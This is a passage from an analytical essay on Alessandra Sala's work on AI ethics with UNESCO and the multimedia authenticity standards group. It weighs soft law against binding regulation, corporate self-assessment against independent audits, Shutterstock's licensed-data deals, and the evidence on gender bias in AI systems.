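Sala's involvement began with the Recommendation's adoption. She told Shutterstock's blog that she was the only industry representative at UNESCO in November 2021 and that she presided over the launch press conference. On the podcast, she said that 194 countries had approved the text, though UNESCO's own count is 193.

On 2 June 2022, UNESCO held a session in Geneva about the RAM and EIA, which it was still developing. According to ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2022), the speakers were to discuss what the tools should cover, and UNESCO expected the tools to help companies as well as countries. The listed speakers included Sala and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, whose exercise on team members' backgrounds later became part of the EIA. Only the programme survives, so it is unclear what Sala advised.

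Sala does not discuss either tool in detail in her recorded statements. On the podcast, she moved from UNESCO's principles to TRUST without mentioning the EIA, although its questions about training data and unequal performance cover much the same ground as her audits. The EIA begins by asking whether a project needs AI at all, but when Sala was asked in a quick-fire round when there is too much AI, she said there never would be, and compared AI to air. An off-the-cuff answer is weak evidence of a considered view, but she says little elsewhere about when a company should decide against using AI.

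After the 2023 interviews, much of the record consists of event programmes. The Internet Governance Forum listed her that year as an online speaker in a Council of Europe session on gender and AI. On 6 February 2024, she took part in a panel called "Bridging the Gap" at the Global Forum in Kranj. Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation reports in *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* that the panelists agreed women must share in decisions about AI. The ministry quotes several of them but not Sala, so this is the panel's conclusion, not necessarily hers. She may have chaired the discussion, because panelist Sara Ratner thanks "Alessandra" at the start of her speech, published by Oxford's Department of Education (2024). The department's *Call for gender-inclusive AI at UNESCO’s Global Forum on Ethics of AI* says there is a recording on YouTube, but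 the written accounts don't quote Sala.

The record of the W4EAI conference in Paris that October is similar. The programme from UNESCO (2024) lists Sala for the opening and closing remarks and, with Leslie and three others, for the panel on AI credentials. W4EAI also launched its Outlook Study that day, a report on how far countries have carried out the Recommendation's gender provisions. Two other experts, Caitlin Corrigan and Eleonora Lamm, were scheduled to present it. GCED Clearinghouse reports the study's finding that most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and quotes Ramos on the need for dedicated budgets, but doesn't quote Sala. The video recording for *Women 4 Ethical Artificial Intelligence* may include her remarks.

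On 10 February 2025, Sala was scheduled to take three minutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris to present the work of a French government advisory group on gender and AI, according to *Workshop on Gender and AI* (2025), from France's Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs. This source is also only a programme and does not describe the group's proposals. In a video message for the launch of Women in AI's Swiss branch that October, she called diversity and inclusion "a shared responsibility", Globethics (2025) reported.

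There is no sign that Sala spoke at the Global Forum in Bangkok or Riyadh. W4EAI ran a session in Bangkok on women leaders in AI, and AMMACHI Labs' *Dr. Bhavani Rao Advocates for Inclusive, Ethical AI at Global UNESCO Forum* (2025) and IEAI, a research institute in Munich, each name a platform member who took part, but neither names Sala. It is unclear whether she spoke in Prague in 2022. She was still appearing for the platform in July 2026, when Globethics' *Gendering AI* (2026) listed her as W4EAI's co-chair for a session at a UN meeting in Geneva. This makes it more likely that she still held the post that summer, although the organisers also gave her former job title at Shutterstock and may have reused an old biography.

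### Standards for media authenticity

Since 2024 Sala has written most about how people can tell where a picture or video came from. On 31 May that year, ITU held a workshop in Geneva on deepfakes and watermarking, the practice of hiding a signal in a file that identifies it as AI-generated. She moderated the final session, on how standards bodies might work together, according to ITU's programme. The workshop led to the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, which she chairs. Its main technical tasks are to map existing standards and find gaps, as ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* explains. The collaboration also gives governments a place to discuss how their policies fit with the standards.

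The group published its first two papers in July 2025. The technical paper sorts existing standards into five clusters: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. The other paper, according to Sala (2025) in *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity*, gives regulators a table of options for what to regulate and how far to go, with checklists for writing rules and preparing for crises. This is her first claim in its most concrete form, with governments choosing their own rules from a common set of options and companies able to use the same technical standards in every country.

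The group members she names include Adobe, Microsoft and Shutterstock, several research institutes, and the human rights organisation Witness. She argues that standards will meet real needs only if countries at every stage of development can influence the technical decisions. But ITU's terms of reference for the group open participation only to representatives of standards bodies and industry consortia. A ministry or charity in a poorer country has no obvious way to join if it belongs to neither, although Witness's membership suggests that the organisers apply the terms loosely.

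By mid-2026 the group had published a comparison of emerging laws on generative AI and an updated technical paper. Sala said one of its student teams was also designing a "compliance passport", a machine-readable record that would stay with a file and show which countries' rules applied to it. The passport would build on a standard from C2PA, an industry coalition, for attaching a tamper-evident history of a file's origin and edits. Shutterstock already uses that standard to label AI-generated images, even though its competitors, Sala said on the podcast, have a large part in running the coalition.

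Sala's position had also broadened. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, she argued that neither detection tools nor regulation could solve the problem alone, and that laws on deepfakes should formally include media literacy, the skills people need to question and check what they see. She prefers media literacy to relying on takedowns partly because it better protects free expression. It also depends more on the public than her earlier proposals did, such as audits carried out before a model is released, because it helps only if people stop to check a picture before they believe it.

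## Whether voluntary tools and company practice are enough

Shutterstock adopted TRUST voluntarily and could drop it. The RAM and EIA are mostly voluntary too. Sala also supports binding rules, so she does not fully belong to either side of the dispute over soft law. The critics discussed here are writing about AI governance in general, not replying to her.

### Soft law and binding law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, applies directly to companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. This treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

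| | UNESCO's Recommendation | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Companies and public bodies | States that ratify it |
| Private companies | Governments should guide them | Duties depend on the risk of the system | Each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties to them directly or use other measures |
| Social scoring | Nobody should use AI for it | Banned | States must consider whether to ban uses that conflict with human rights |
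| Penalty | None | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses | None, but states report to one another |

Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026) records a UNESCO panel in India at which Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argued for binding law. Drawing on the experience of social media, he said that governments that wait for problems to appear may be too late to undo them. The EU's AI Act therefore bans some uses, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and regulates other high-risk ones in healthcare and the courts.

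The best argument for soft law is its reach. All 193 states could accept the Recommendation partly because it carried no penalties, and a country without a technical regulator could not enforce a copy of the EU's AI Act. UNESCO's officials differ over how much regulation hinders innovation. The panel's moderator, a UNESCO economist, said in her opening remarks that she knew of no study showing that heavy regulation had made the pharmaceutical industry less innovative. Tawfik Jelassi, an assistant director-general, then said he saw a conflict between innovation and regulation but not between innovation and ethics.

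Companies seem to pay more attention to law than to voluntary frameworks. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined what 2,972 companies disclose about AI. Only 13% said they followed a formal framework. Of these, 53% cited the EU AI Act, though nearly half operate outside the EU. Next were a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST (12%) and the ISO/IEC standards (10%). UNESCO's Recommendation was also an option but ranked lower, so at most slightly over 1% of the whole sample cited it.

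The researchers concluded that the Act's lead makes "a strong case for mandatory reporting", which is striking because UNESCO co-published the report. The comparison is a little unfair to the Recommendation, which UNESCO wrote mainly for governments. Companies that sell AI in the EU also have to follow the Act, so citing it is weak evidence of what they would do by choice.

Governments have taken more interest in the Recommendation. In February 2024, UNESCO counted more than 50 countries working to carry it out (*AI Ethics*, press release). UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that more than 70 were carrying out a RAM by November 2025. That total does not separate countries that have finished from those that have only begun.

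Outside donors pay for much of this work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has funded projects in 15 countries and Japan has funded others in 24, while the EU is supporting pilots of both the RAM and the EIA in 18, for a total of at most 57 countries. Donors make assessments possible where governments could not afford them, but a government also loses little if it ignores a roadmap it did not pay for.

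Several governments have used UNESCO's work in their national strategies:

- Egypt included its RAM's recommendations in its AI strategy for 2025–2030, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. The RAM report was not yet public when the minister launched it, so outsiders could not compare the two documents.
- Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Mauritius drew on the Recommendation for their AI or digital strategies, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO.
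- El Salvador advanced its national AI agenda after receiving its RAM report, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes.

India published its RAM report in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. It is probably too early to judge what the report has changed.

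None of these results is a law or a dedicated budget. Chile comes closest, having introduced an AI bill after its RAM. It is also hard to tell how much a RAM contributed to a strategy that a government was already writing. In Ghana, even the order of events is unclear. CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy* describes the national strategy as still to come when the RAM began, but Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO date the strategy to August 2025.

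The RAMs have also revealed problems that an AI law alone could not solve. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in cities. In South Africa, only 15% of the population had basic computer skills. UNESCO reports that Chile's ministries lacked clear coordination on data, which made it hard for agencies to share information securely. Countries like these need money and trained staff as well as rules, and a voluntary assessment can at least help them decide where to start.

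After ministers met behind closed doors at the Riyadh forum on 15 September 2026, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, an AI ethics research centre in Riyadh, issued a joint statement. It called on UNESCO to give states more help in writing national strategies and asked for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). The passages that article quotes contain no deadline, target or promise of money. More than 60 ministers and other representatives attended the forum, but the three sponsors issued the statement in their own names, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reports.

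Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, told delegates that countries should share principles but adapt policies to their own priorities, Xinhua reported. His position is similar to Sala's view of the Recommendation and leaves the same question open, because a government can adapt a principle until little of it remains.

Latin American and Caribbean governments have been somewhat more specific. They met in Santo Domingo and agreed on priorities for 2026–2027, following earlier declarations in Santiago and Montevideo, according to UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026). The stated period at least gives outsiders a date for checking progress.

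Researchers could test whether the RAM works by comparing similar countries with and without one, and counting the laws passed, money spent and complaints resolved over the next few years. UNESCO is already preparing a synthesis of completed RAMs. The synthesis would be more useful if it listed the recommendations each government had carried out and those it had rejected.

### Self-assessment and outside checks

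In February 2024, eight organisations signed a commitment at the Global Forum in Kranj to apply the Recommendation. Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) names them as Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, INNIT and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Shutterstock was not among them. The signatories promised to look for harmful effects, test systems before release and deal with any problems they found. UNESCO said the agreement "compels" them to do their part, but its announcement described no inspections or penalties.

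UNESCO also has a Business Council for Ethics of AI, which Microsoft and Telefónica were co-chairing when the eight signed. The council's tasks include helping to design and carry out the EIA. UNESCO announced that Salesforce had agreed to join the council and support the EIA framework. Companies that build AI know which questions their engineers can answer, so their advice could make the EIA more practical. But Microsoft and Salesforce also sell software to governments, and because officials may use the EIA to judge their products, both companies have a reason to prefer easy questions.

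No council member appears to have published a completed EIA, so outsiders cannot tell whether doing one has led a company to change or cancel a product. The EU-backed pilots may produce the first good evidence if the agencies involved publish their answers.

Company disclosures suggest that formal oversight of AI is much more common than oversight in daily work. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 40% of companies reported oversight of AI by their board or a committee. Only 12% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and fewer than 3% reported a formal register of their AI models. Some 72% reported no impact assessment of AI, and 7% reported one on human rights. Very few disclosed third-party audits, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*.

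These figures measure only what companies disclose, and some may do more. The researchers had a language model search company documents and record only explicit statements, and people then checked at least 10% of the sample. Only 14 companies are thanked for actively sharing their practices. Thomson Reuters was therefore wrong to write that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", although customers and investors can't rely on assessments they don't know about.

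Scholars had doubts about corporate AI ethics before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI developers with doctors, whose profession also relies on broad principles. Doctors have a duty to put patients first, long-established professional norms, tested ways of applying their principles, and regulators who can end their careers. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of these. A developer's duty is usually to an employer, whose interests may differ from those of the people the system affects. By this argument, a company can ignore even a competent and honest in-house audit when the findings threaten a profitable product.

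The best argument for self-assessment is that companies have information nobody else has. Their engineers can inspect the training data, compare versions of a model and fix a fault before the public sees it, while outside auditors often arrive after release. Customers can also push companies to be careful. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, told the panel in India that businesses want to know how to monitor and control AI and who is responsible for it. But Digital Watch reports that Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, was not sure that industry was putting people at the centre.

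However, outsiders can learn a lot without a company's data. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and published their error rates. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31% of these women, and Kairos's, also not covered, misclassified 23%. The companies could presumably have run the same test themselves, so publicity seems to have prompted the improvements.

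This kind of audit shows that a fault exists but often doesn't show why. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a system may miss problems or misunderstand their causes. They proposed giving auditors access to a model's inner workings and to information about how developers built it, with safeguards for trade secrets. If that is feasible, a company's control of the data is a reason to give auditors access rather than leave the checking to the company.

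A direct test would use both methods on one system. The company would complete an EIA and file it with a third party, and independent auditors would then examine the system without seeing the company's answers. If they found few additional faults, self-assessment would look much stronger. If they found serious ones, it would matter whether the company had missed them or rated them as minor.

### Shutterstock as a test case

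Sala's example depends heavily on what Shutterstock says about itself. The company has a commercial interest in licensed data. Katie Paul and Anna Tong of Reuters reported in *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024) that Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple had made deals with Shutterstock, initially worth $25 million to $50 million each. The deals support Sala's claim that licensed data can be good business, but they don't show that buyers value diversity, since buyers may mainly want a large collection with little legal risk.

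The deals also suggest how little a typical contributor might receive. If Shutterstock had passed on the whole of a $50 million deal, its 3 million contributors would have received an average of about $17 each, or about six cents for each of the 825 million items in the library. The company shares only part of its revenue, so the real average would be lower, though photographers with large portfolios would get much more. Several deals a year would raise the total, but most contributors would still receive too little to count as an income.

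Very few Shutterstock contributors had opted out of data deals by late 2023. Some of the rest were probably content, but others may have forgotten their accounts or never learned they could opt out. An opt-in system would test consent better, because silence would no longer count as agreement. A survey could also show whether contributors think the payments are fair.

No independent audit of Shutterstock's models or its payments to contributors appears to be public. An outsider could test its image generator for stereotypes by collecting many pictures, as in the surgeon example. Checking the payments, or whether the grants to underrepresented artists had changed the training data, would require the company's records. Shutterstock could answer much of this by publishing the results of the audits Sala described in 2023, including any that failed.

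### Women in AI, diverse data and bias

Sala argues that diverse teams build better products and that diverse data makes models fairer. The evidence is stronger for the second claim, though diverse data does not remove every kind of bias.

W4EAI's Outlook Study (UNESCO, 2024) covers women's participation in AI, gender in AI policy, and AI's effects on gender equality. It draws on case studies of healthcare, work, stereotypes in generative AI, surveillance and gender-based violence, according to IEAI, whose director worked on it. The study ends with nine recommendations for carrying out the gender chapter of UNESCO's Recommendation, which focus mainly on better data collection, targeted measures and more inclusive policymaking. It also presents the RAM and EIA as starting points for improvement.

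The Outlook Study documents both the shortage of women in AI and the harm that AI systems can do to women, but case studies cannot show how far the shortage causes the harm. Its contributors belong to a platform that UNESCO created to promote the gender chapter, so they were not neutral judges of UNESCO's tools. They also found that data broken down by gender were often missing, which limits what anyone can conclude about progress.

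*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), an experiment by Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Samuel Deng and colleagues, tested the two explanations. About 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly gave some engineers better training data, and others reminders about bias or technical advice. Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased algorithms. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

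That last result gives some support to Sala's case for diverse teams. A mixed team can do better even if its women engineers are no less biased than the men, as long as the members make different mistakes and the team combines their work. But the engineers in the experiment worked alone and had no say over what to build or whether to release it. Diverse leadership might matter more in those decisions.

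Field evidence also points to training data as a cause of poor performance. UNESCO reports that in Senegal, farming and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in the countryside or in local languages. More rural data would address the cause directly. Microsoft likewise credited new training data for part of the improvement in its face analysis after Buolamwini and Gebru's audit.

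However, an audit that only counts men and women can miss bias. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan analysed 1.4 million online images and videos, along with nine language models. Women appeared younger than men across occupations, especially in well-paid and prestigious ones. When ChatGPT wrote and rated CVs, it presented women as younger and less experienced, and it gave older men higher ratings. A picture library with equal numbers of men and women in every job could still teach a model that senior professionals are men, and only an audit that examined age and gender together would detect this.

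In some cases the people affected may not want AI to make images of them, even better ones. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS consulted its Indigenous Advisory Council about AI-generated images of First Nations, Inuit and Métis people. With the council's guidance, TELUS raised concerns about stereotypes and inaccuracies, then publicly promised not to use AI to make images or art of Indigenous Peoples. The account relies on information from TELUS and does not show whether the company has kept its promise. But the council helped decide that the company should not make the images, a kind of influence missing from Sala's examples at Shutterstock.

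The effect of diverse teams remains the hardest part to test. Researchers could give mixed and single-sex teams the same brief, budget and data, then have independent auditors compare the resulting models without knowing who built them. The researchers should also record which risks each team noticed and which features it rejected, because a team's most useful decision may not be visible in the finished product.
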